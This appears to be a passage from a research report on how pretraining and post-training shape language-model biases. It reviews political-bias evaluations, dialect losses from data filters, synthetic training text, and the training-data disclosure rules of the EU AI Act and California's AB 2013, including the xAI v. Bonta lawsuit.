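In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum for the same reward and penalty, so the difference between them must come from the settings, PPO's separate reward model, or how far each run got toward the optimum. In practice, a dataset that a developer designs to correct a stance may have little effect under one algorithm and a large effect under another. DPO was also better at strengthening an existing lean than at reversing one.

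### Training aimed at political balance

Commercial developers train against political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One of these traits is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. On its website, the company also gives Claude standing instructions to be even-handed.

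It measures the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in a pair make similar requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. Another model judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. In November 2025, the scores were:

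| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The conditions were not equal, because the Claude, Grok and Llama models had their standing instructions and the other two had none. Anthropic's more recent *System Card* (2026), published in September, avoids this problem for Claude by reporting scores without standing instructions. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Claude Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. The new model also refused fewer political requests, 2.1 percent compared with 5.1 percent, so it did not become more balanced by declining to answer.

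OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

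OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure depends mostly on how often people ask about politics. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, the rate among those responses could be as high as 1 percent.

These measurements are good evidence that aligned models can treat the two sides similarly, but they do not show how much post-training contributed. Neither company published scores for its base models, and successive models also differ in their pretraining. Anthropic's prompts all come from one side or the other, so a model could write equally good essays for both and still lean left when a question names no side. Anthropic notes that other measures of political bias might give quite different results.

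#### Who grades the answers

Both companies used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by having GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. However, models trained on similar text may share biases, so their agreement does not show that their grades are fair.

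The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

#### Independent checks

*Clash of Languages* (2026), a study by outside researchers, applied Anthropic's grading method to prompts in several languages and found that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Waight and colleagues found that models' answers about governments also vary with language. Anthropic's own test covers mainly American politics, so a high score on it does not guarantee balance elsewhere.

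A model's score on a political bias test can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six leading models and argues that a single score combines the model's own lean, its adjustment to the kind of person who would ask such questions, and the balance of the questions. It recommends repeating each test with different stated identities for the asker. If part of a model's apparent slant is sycophancy, some of what looks like a political stance from pretraining may come from supervised fine-tuning.

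The same study found that the political compass test is unbalanced. A neutral model would score slightly to the right on it. The models scored strongly to the left, so correcting the test would make their answers look further left.

#### Social bias in the same models

The September 2026 system card also gives results for BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias that the small models in Yahia and colleagues' study could not answer reliably. One question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks who was forgetful. Without further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and Claude Mythos 5.1 gave that answer every time.

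When the text did identify the person, accuracy was 89.9 percent. The errors leaned slightly against stereotypes, with a bias score of −0.91 percent. When the correct answer would have confirmed a stereotype, the model was a little more likely to say that it could not tell. Targeted training may have caused this small overcorrection, but again there is no base model to compare with. BBQ names the groups directly, so a good score does not rule out the kind of covert bias that Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect.

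### Which stage each bias comes from

Associations between words, such as between a nationality and a trait, come mainly from pretraining, and later training changes them little. Biases in how a model responds to a user, such as agreeing too readily, come mainly from supervised fine-tuning, which makes sense because fine-tuning is the first stage devoted to answering people.

| Bias | Main stage, on present evidence | Reason for caution |
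|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped associations | Pretraining | The models were small and had light post-training |
| Overall gender balance in stories | Post-training, which can reverse it | The fine-tuning data do not explain the reversal |
| Cognitive biases | Pretraining influences the direction, and fine-tuning brings some of them out | Scores vary widely between seeds |
| Following a user's opinion or other cues | Supervised fine-tuning | Base models do poorly on the test, and Qwen2.5 is an exception |
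| Endorsing stereotypes when asked | Supervised fine-tuning | The models may simply say yes more often |
| Political stance | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | The data at both stages lean the same way |
| Unequal treatment of political sides | Post-training probably reduces it | Developers do not publish scores for base models |

Political stance is the hardest bias to attribute to either pretraining or later training. Cross-tuning could help separate the effects of the two stages, but it would require base models with clearly different political leans, which are hard to find because the large web corpora are so alike.

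## What a description of pretraining data should reveal

A good description of pretraining data would let readers predict some of a model's biases before anyone tested it. Researchers have proposed ways to document datasets since at least 2018, but the early proposals suited collections much smaller than a modern corpus.

### From datasheets to web corpora

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe whose language a dataset contains, partly to mitigate system bias. The same year, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record how people collected a dataset, what is in it and what it is for. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that such practices are hard to apply to web text, partly because web pages often give no information about their authors.

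Developers therefore trained models on text that nobody had described. In 2021, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent called this problem "documentation debt" and wrote a datasheet for one such dataset, BookCorpus, a collection of 7,185 self-published novels used in training the early language model BERT. They criticized the collection for copyright violations, poor quality control and unbalanced representation.

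For web corpora, Dodge and colleagues recommend documenting where the text came from, what it contains and what the filters removed. They also want anyone who builds a dataset to measure the social biases in its text.

Casper and colleagues list 11 things that developers who use RLHF should disclose. The first is a description of pretraining, with details about the data "to make apparent possible biases that pretraining can cause". They do not specify which details would be enough. They suggest that developers could give sensitive details privately to auditors. The next section covers the lists that the European Union and California have since written into law.

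The experiments on bias point to eight items that would help a reader:

| What to disclose | Bias it could help predict |
|---|---|
| Sources and their weights | Political slant and the outlook of a site's typical users |
| Repetition | Which of those skews carry extra weight in training |
| Filter rules | Missing dialects, occupations, regions and topics |
| Languages and dialects | Slanted answers about governments, and prejudice against dialect speakers |
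| Dates | Outdated attitudes, and gaps where news outlets blocked crawlers |
| Synthetic text and the model that wrote it | Habits of aligned models, such as agreeing with the user |
| Mid-training data | Late changes in stance or behavior |
| Measured stances and associations | The direction and strength of political stances and stereotypes |

### Sources, weights and repetition

Knowing who writes or selects a source's text can suggest its slant, but a list of sources that says only "web" does not give readers this information. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from links that had received at least three upvotes on Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016 in which 71 percent of Reddit users were men, and 43 percent called themselves liberal compared with 19 percent conservative. In an open replica of the GPT-2 dataset,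 1 percent of the sites supplied 75 percent of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

The list also needs to give each source's share of the training data. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper about a language model for finance, reports that C4, a filtered web corpus, supplied 138 billion tokens, or 19.48 percent of training, and that a copy of English Wikipedia from July 1, 2022, supplied 24 billion, or 3.35 percent. Because C4 is public, readers can look up its peculiarities, such as an unusually large number of patents.

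The weight reported for each source has to account for repetition. If a model reads one source five times and everything else once, a source with 2 percent of the distinct text makes up about 9 percent of training. Olmo 3's training data repeats the highest-scoring web text up to seven times, so a source's size before repetition would be a poor guide to its influence.

Some developers no longer choose their data mixture by source. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, safety and other properties, and used these labels to optimize the mixture document by document. Two documents from the same site could have very different chances of being used in training. To anticipate a bias in such a corpus, a reader would need to know the labels and how the team used them.

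### How a filter changes the mixture

Suppose a crawl contains 900 documents in the standard language and 100 in a dialect. If a filter keeps 40 percent of the standard documents and 10 percent of the dialect ones, 360 standard documents and 10 dialect documents remain. The dialect's share falls from 10 percent to 2.7 percent, although the list of sources has not changed.

In general, let $d$ be the dialect's share before filtering and $d'$ its share afterward. If the filter keeps a fraction $k_d$ of the dialect documents and $k_s$ of the standard ones, then

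$$\frac{d'}{1-d'} = \frac{d}{1-d}\cdot\frac{k_d}{k_s}$$

The change depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which is 1 to 4 here. Reporting that the filter kept 37 percent of all documents would not reveal this ratio, because a filter that kept 37 percent of each kind would leave the dialect at 10 percent. Using each surviving dialect document four times would restore the 10 percent, but the model would learn the dialect from only a tenth of the crawl's dialect documents.

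#### Older filters

Dodge and colleagues measured removal rates for C4. Its makers had discarded every document that contained a word from a blocklist originally used to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. Among documents that a classifier had labeled by dialect, the blocklist removed 42 percent of those in African American English, 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. Only about 31 percent of a sample of removed documents belonged to groups of largely sexual text. Others were about medicine, law or politics, and the blocklist was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation.

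The blocklist still accounts for little of the dialect's scarcity. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the documents in C4, and the formula implies that it would have made up only about 0.11 percent without the blocklist. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) reports the same 0.11 percent from a count of documents in the version of C4 without the blocklist. The crawl itself and the other filters must account for the rest of the scarcity.

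Other developers filtered for quality with a classifier instead of a word list. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which favored pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. Where home values were twice as high, the average score was about one percentage point higher.

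Topic mattered much more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The classifier did not distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, so its "quality" score did not measure accuracy.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and English-language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The quality classifiers tended to favor topics common in the text their makers had chosen as examples of quality. A GPT-3-style filter that discarded the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages would remove 33 percent of the pages by home inspectors. If a filter modeled on Reddit links kept only the highest-scoring tenth, it would keep 34 percent of the pages by software engineers.

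One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from East Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the East Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names that the detector did not recognize as English. Contrary to the expected pattern of privilege, the filters generally favored pages by individuals over those by organizations, and their scores had no significant relationship with a country's economic output. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers use several in sequence, which can multiply the losses.

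#### Newer filters

These studies cover filters that developers used up to 2023. More recent filters often depend on the judgment of an aligned model. For example, the popular web corpus FineWeb-Edu contains pages that a classifier rated as educational, and *SmolLM2* (2025) notes that this classifier learned from ratings by Llama 3 70B Instruct. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German training data, reports that some of the pages that such a filter scored low contained useful information but did not present it as a lesson.

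Readers need to know a filter's score threshold as well as its name to estimate its effect. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens, while a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion.

Deas and colleagues estimated that African American English makes up 0.03 percent of documents in the original FineWeb corpus and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth as much. They also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American English and in mainstream White English, and 13 of the filters were more likely to remove the documents in African American English. A developer could run the same test on its own filters and publish the removal rates for each dialect.

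### Languages, dialects and dates

The Qwen3 corpus has 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, but the number of languages means little without each language's share of the tokens. mC4, a multilingual version of C4, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Readers could use the shares to decide where to look for political slant, since state media can supply a large part of the text in a language with few web pages.

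A description also needs to list filter settings by language. A limit on average word length that suits English could remove ordinary text in a language with longer words. *FineWeb2* (2025) therefore adapted several such limits to each language.

"English" is a vague description of a corpus. Dodge and colleagues found that 51 percent of sampled C4 pages were on servers in the United States. India, which has one of the largest English-speaking populations, had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03 percent as many. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures are only a rough guide to where the writers live.

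Counts of dialect documents can be inaccurate, and even an accurate count would not show how the documents portray the dialect's speakers. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that a classifier had assigned to the dialect. Of the texts assigned with at least 90 percent confidence, only 23 percent had recognizable features of the dialect. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or artists' names.

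Of the texts in the final corpus that did have such features, the annotators judged 51 percent unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies that imitated the dialect in their advertising. A model might learn a caricature of the dialect from such text, and this could be one source of the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found. Deas and colleagues did not test this on models.

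Dates matter because attitudes and crawlers' access to websites both change over time. Dodge and colleagues looked up when the Internet Archive first recorded each page in a sample of C4 and estimated that 92 percent were from 2011 to 2019. Readers could expect a model trained on C4 to reflect the opinions of that decade. In a newer corpus, dates would show how much of the news comes from after mid-2024, when many independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers and government-controlled outlets mostly did not.

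### Text that aligned models chose or wrote

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 illustrates why readers need to know which models helped to make a corpus. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes four ways in which earlier models shaped its 18 trillion tokens of pretraining data:

- Chat versions of Qwen2 scored documents for quality.
- They also sorted documents by subject, so that the developers could include less shopping, social media and entertainment and more science and technology.
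- Qwen2-72B-Instruct and a mathematical version of it wrote new text, particularly about mathematics, code and general knowledge.
- Reward models then screened the new text.

Reward models usually learn from judgments of chatbot answers. Such judgments may therefore have influenced the Qwen2.5 base model's training data, before the model had any preference training of its own. Some of the influence may come from an older model, CodeQwen1.5. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) states that CodeQwen1.5 generated part of the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder, and Qwen2.5 also used training data from this sister model.

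A Qwen2.5 "base model" may therefore already have biases that Qwen2 acquired in post-training. This could be why it followed misleading cues much more often than the other base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. Pretraining two models on corpora that differ only in whether they include text from aligned models would test this directly.

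The Qwen2.5 case also makes the evidence that biases persist harder to interpret. Yahia and colleagues found that the base and post-trained versions of a small Qwen2.5 model represented social groups in much the same way. Some of the shared bias could have come from Qwen2's post-training, so the similarity alone does not show that the bias came from human writing.

Many other developers put synthetic text into their corpora, and they differ in how precisely they describe it:

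- *K2-V2* (2025), about an openly documented model, identifies Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 as the author of about 950 billion words of questions and answers.
- *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), about models for Portuguese, names three Qwen2.5 chat models and the kind of text each one wrote.
- *Hunyuan-Large* (2024), about a Tencent model, describes a four-step process for making instructions with answers, which became part of the pretraining data.
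- Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens, mostly by rephrasing web pages. They do not name the models that wrote this text in their account of the data.

If all of Trinity's synthetic text went into the 20-trillion-token pool for its largest model, it made up about 40 percent of that pool. Without the names of the models that wrote the text, a reader cannot judge what biases it might carry. Anyone can test the Mistral model that wrote K2-V2's questions. In the sycophancy study, it followed misleading cues in half of the usable cases. Questions and answers based on web documents may not pass on this tendency, but a reader would at least know to check for it.

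A description should also identify the models that wrote any synthetic text, because those models may have political leanings. Nvidia audited the synthetic fine-tuning data for its Nemotron 3 Nano model and found that some of the models that wrote the data occasionally gave answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted "nationalistic narratives". Nvidia removed such answers by searching for phrases like "our values" (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025), but a search like this would miss a slant expressed in different words. Developers who use synthetic text in pretraining have the same problem on a much larger scale.

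### The order of the text

A description should cover mid-training separately, because documents about AI had larger effects on base models when Tice and colleagues added them late in training. Totals for all of training can hide such text. Trinity Large's training had three phases, with tokens in the ratio 13 to 4 to 3 and a growing share of code, mathematics and science. A source that appeared only in the last phase and made up 1 percent of all training tokens would make up almost 7 percent of that phase.

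The text used late in training can also be of a different kind. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), an aligned Qwen model turned web pages into questions and answers for mid-training. *Gemma* (2024), Google's paper on its first Gemma models, describes increasing the weight of "relevant, high-quality data" toward the end of training. Readers can tell from this that the mixture changed, but not which way any bias might have moved.

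### Why the list needs measurements

Among the 25 models that Yahia and colleagues compared, models with quite different sources had similar bias profiles, so a list of sources would not have helped much to predict stereotypes. A reader also could not have reliably worked out a mixture's score from the scores of its parts. On StereoSet, a model trained only on the Dolma corpus scored 61.0 percent and one trained only on DCLM, another web corpus, scored 61.9 percent. A model trained on a blend with 75 percent DCLM scored 63.5 percent, higher than either.

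The effects of filters were equally hard to predict. Keeping only the tenth of documents that one quality classifier rated highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. The decrease may be due to chance, since it is about as large as the difference expected between two training runs with different random seeds. That would weaken the evidence that a filter's effect depends on the corpus, but the example still gives no way to predict a bias from the filter's name.

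Measurements of the text itself have done better. The strongest stereotypes in the models tended to match the strongest word associations in their corpora, and the models leaned the same way politically as their data. In an early example, Dodge and colleagues found that 73.2 percent of the words with an emotional tone were positive in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", compared with 65.7 percent in paragraphs that mentioned "Arab". A question-answering model built on C4 showed the same bias when it had to choose between members of different ethnic groups.

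Dodge and colleagues picked these two groups because the model treated them very differently, so the match is less convincing than a prediction made in advance would be. The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles but absent in its Al Jazeera articles. Still, they doubt that developers could control many biases at once just by choosing which sites to include.

A measurement should describe the text in the proportions used in training, after filtering and repetition. It should also include the error rates of any classifier used, which can be high, as with labels for African American English. Even a perfect measurement could not predict everything about the aligned model. For example, post-training reversed the overall gender balance of OLMo 7B's stories.

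For broad political stances, outsiders could reasonably measure a public corpus instead of relying on disclosure, because these stances were nearly the same in the corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared. This works less well for dialects, whose shares can vary widely. Among general-purpose open corpora, Deas and colleagues found that between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents were in African American English, a 25-fold difference. A public corpus would also be a poor substitute for trillions of tokens that an unnamed model generated for one developer.

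### Levels of disclosure

Existing descriptions range from a few sentences to the complete text:

| Level | Example | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| General summary | *Gemma* | Learn that rules and classifiers removed "harmful or low-quality content" |
| Account of the process | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | Identify models whose biases might have entered the corpus |
| Sources with amounts | *BloombergGPT* | Look up known skews in public sources and estimate their weight |
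| Code without the text | C4 as first released | Rebuild the corpus and measure it |
| Full corpus | Olmo 3 | Measure any property of the text, including ones the developer never considered |
| Full corpus and removed text | C4 as released by Dodge and colleagues | Also measure what each major filter removed |

The differences between levels depend partly on cost. Running the code to recreate C4 cost thousands of dollars, which is why Dodge and colleagues published the text. Their release includes a version from before most of the filtering, which has 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 156 billion in the final corpus. They could not have learned most of what they did about the blocklist from the final corpus alone.

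A corpus still needs a summary when its full text is released. Deas and colleagues could search eight corpora completely but had to rely on samples of the four largest. Releases can also become incomplete. By the time of their study, only the non-copyrighted parts of the Pile and the first RedPajama corpus were available.

A developer that cannot release its corpus could still publish the results of measurements that outsiders specify. This would reveal more about likely biases than a longer list of sources, without requiring the developer to share any text. Outsiders would have to trust the figures unless an auditor had access to the corpus, the kind of access Casper and colleagues propose for sensitive details.

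## What the law requires and what developers publish

Two laws now require developers to publish some information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. Neither law requires developers to measure the stances, stereotypes or dialects in their corpora. Anyone predicting a model's biases from these disclosures must rely on lists of sources, dates and data types, which developers have often kept vague.

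### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. This includes developers of free and open-source models. They must all use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

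The law requires the summary mainly to help people enforce their legal rights, particularly copyright. The preamble to the Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and it protects trade secrets. Predicting bias is a secondary official use. The Commission hopes that companies building products on a model will use the summary to judge how diverse the training data are and to guard against discrimination, and that researchers will use it to study the model's limitations.

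The summary has to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. The table lists the main fields and the answers given in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI dated this document September 2, the day before it placed the model on the EU market.

| Field | What the developer must give | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each kind of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text |
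| Languages | A description, focused on the EU's official languages | Multilingual, with "strong English coverage" |
| Other characteristics | Regional or demographic features, if readily available and relevant | The corpus aims for broad coverage of topics, places and languages |
| Public datasets | The names of large ones and a general description of the rest | Common Crawl, plus reference works, scientific text, code and other material |
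| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licenses, and for what kinds of data | Neither yes nor no, but partnerships that may include access to non-public content |
| Other private data | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | Third-party data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled data | The crawler, its behavior, the dates, the kinds of site and the top 10 percent of domain names | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026, with kinds of site but no domain names |
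| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and some unnamed models |
| Other sources | A description | Data that OpenAI and its vendors created, some of it with experienced professionals |
| Processing | How the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | The crawler respects opt-outs, and filters screen for illegal material |

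#### What the form leaves out

The Commission decided not to require developers to disclose their exact data mixture, because it wanted to protect their trade secrets. The size field is also coarse. Its middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same category as a corpus of 2 billion tokens. Developers do not have to report how often they repeated a source.

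A developer must name each large public dataset it used, meaning one that supplies more than 3 percent of the model's public data of a given type, such as text. OpenAI named only Common Crawl, so if it applied the rule correctly, no other public dataset supplied more than 3 percent of the model's public text. But Common Crawl covers so much of the web that readers can infer little from its name about the text left after filtering. A developer that uses only part of a large dataset is supposed to describe its general approach to choosing that part. OpenAI mentions filtering for quality and safety but does not give the criteria.

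The form doesn't cover most other questions about filters. Its section on processing covers the removal of illegal content but excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable. Its section on synthetic data excludes models that only clean or label text. A developer could therefore leave out a quality classifier like the one behind FineWeb-Edu, which sharply reduced the share of African American English. It could also leave out scoring by chat models like that used to filter Qwen2.5's corpus.

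#### The list of websites

The list of domain names is the most promising field for predicting political slant. Developers must list the top 10 percent of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies may list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Web text tends to be concentrated on a few sites, as it was in the replica of GPT-2's dataset, so even a short list could cover most of the crawled text. A reader could search the list for state media and for news outlets with a known slant, although developers do not have to report how much text came from each site.

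However, the list covers only pages that the developer or a contractor crawled. Pages taken from Common Crawl count as a public dataset instead. On this form, the developers of Olmo 3 would have to list the sites where their own crawler collected PDFs, but none of the sites behind the web pages that make up most of the corpus. Waight and colleagues also found that text from Chinese state media spreads to other sites, so searching the list for official outlets would miss much of it.

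OpenAI gave only categories, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". This appears to fall short, because the form specifies a list of names and suggests supplying it as a file. The European Commission's explanatory notice does leave some room for OpenAI's answer by describing the field as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for a correction. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

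#### What a reader could predict about GPT-6 Astra

The field on synthetic data is more helpful. OpenAI named three of the models that wrote training text, so anyone can test those models for sycophancy or political slant and then look for the same tendencies in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did not disclose how much text those models wrote or at which stage of training it used the text. It also used specialized internal and third-party models that it did not name.

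OpenAI designed its crawler, GPTBot, to respect robots.txt, a file that websites use to tell crawlers which pages not to access. Independent public broadcasters block crawlers more often than government-controlled outlets do, so the controlled outlets may be overrepresented among the state media in the crawled text. OpenAI's agreements with news organizations could offset this, but the summary contains no figures that would show whether the imbalance exists.

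### Who has published a summary

The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for the first year. Developers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. They must also update a summary after further training, normally every six months.

Large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that a search had found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI has since published at least three. It dated two of them days before enforcement began: *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (July 29, 2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (July 30, 2026).

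Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from smaller developers. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but could not tell whether Microsoft meant it as the legal summary. To grade these, they broke the form into 242 checks. An answer scored 1 if it was sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and answers to important questions counted for more. The "transparency" score combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The "usefulness" score combines how easy the information is to reach and to understand.

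| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft left whole sections out of its document. Where it should have said whether it had trained the model on public data, it wrote that it follows the laws on personal information.

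These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria AI got an A for usefulness even though it used only licensed data, about which the form requires very little. SpeakLeash volunteered details that could help predict a bias, such as its use of Polish legal and administrative text and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. It got only a C+ for usefulness, scoring lowest on the part about crawled data.

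The scores also depend on judgment. One evaluator graded each summary and a second checked the result, so their lack of recorded disagreements is weak evidence that others would reach the same grades. Blankvoort and colleagues found the summaries hard to compare because many answers are free text, and hard to find because developers have no common place to publish them.

### California's twelve topics

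California's Civil Code section 3111, the main provision of AB 2013, requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The requirement covers generative AI systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022, including free ones. Developers must also post documentation before each substantial modification.

AB 2013 has no general exemption for small companies or developers of open models (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It exempts certain systems for security, aircraft and national defense. The law sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through the state's unfair competition law.

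The documentation must include a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses twelve topics. The table compares these topics with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*.

| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
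| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Intellectual property | Some data may be under copyright and some are in the public domain |
| Purchase or licensing | Partners provide access to some data |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy |
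| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Used |

The disclosure touches on every topic in under 300 words, but it covers all of OpenAI's systems together, so a reader could not use it to tell one model from another. It is also hard to reconcile with the company's European summary, which dates the crawled data from about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to archived pages that someone else collected.

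xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, also named only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped well short of describing specific datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their own disclosures on these two.

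Nobody could predict a particular bias from OpenAI's California disclosure. Most of its statements would be true of almost any large chatbot, and none of the twelve topics is about languages, regions or the people who wrote the text. In its EU disclosure, OpenAI named its crawler, a large public dataset and three of the models that generated synthetic text. The European form has a separate field for each of these facts, which makes it harder to answer in generalities.

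### xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The case, *xAI v. Bonta*, is about three constitutional claims: that California is compelling the company to speak, that it is taking the company's trade secrets without compensation, and that the law is too vague.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. How strict the limit is depends on the test a court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts apply a more lenient test to laws that regulate commercial speech, such as factual statements about a product.

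California argues that the summaries are statements of this kind. It says they help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from. AI researchers and two nonprofits supported the state in a brief to the appeals court, arguing that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Undisclosed data can, for example, include illegal material or questions from tests that developers later use to advertise the model. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another supporting brief, in which the institute argues for a relaxed legal test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

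xAI points out that the legislature meant AB 2013 to help "identify and mitigate biases", as the National Law Review reports, and argues that this purpose calls for strict scrutiny. The reasoning is that bias in AI is politically controversial, and courts have been less willing to treat a required disclosure as ordinary product information when its subject is controversial. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in reply that the law does not require developers to report on bias.

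That reply helps California in court, but it also shows how little the law does about bias. A law requiring developers to publish the political stances or stereotypes in their corpora would be much more informative, but xAI would have a much stronger objection to it. California could reduce that legal risk by requiring plain counts, such as the share of documents in each language, and letting others decide whether the counts amount to a bias.

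#### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI argues that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI was using, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and the reverse, according to PPC Land. In its reply brief on appeal, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California answers that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret that it would have to publish.

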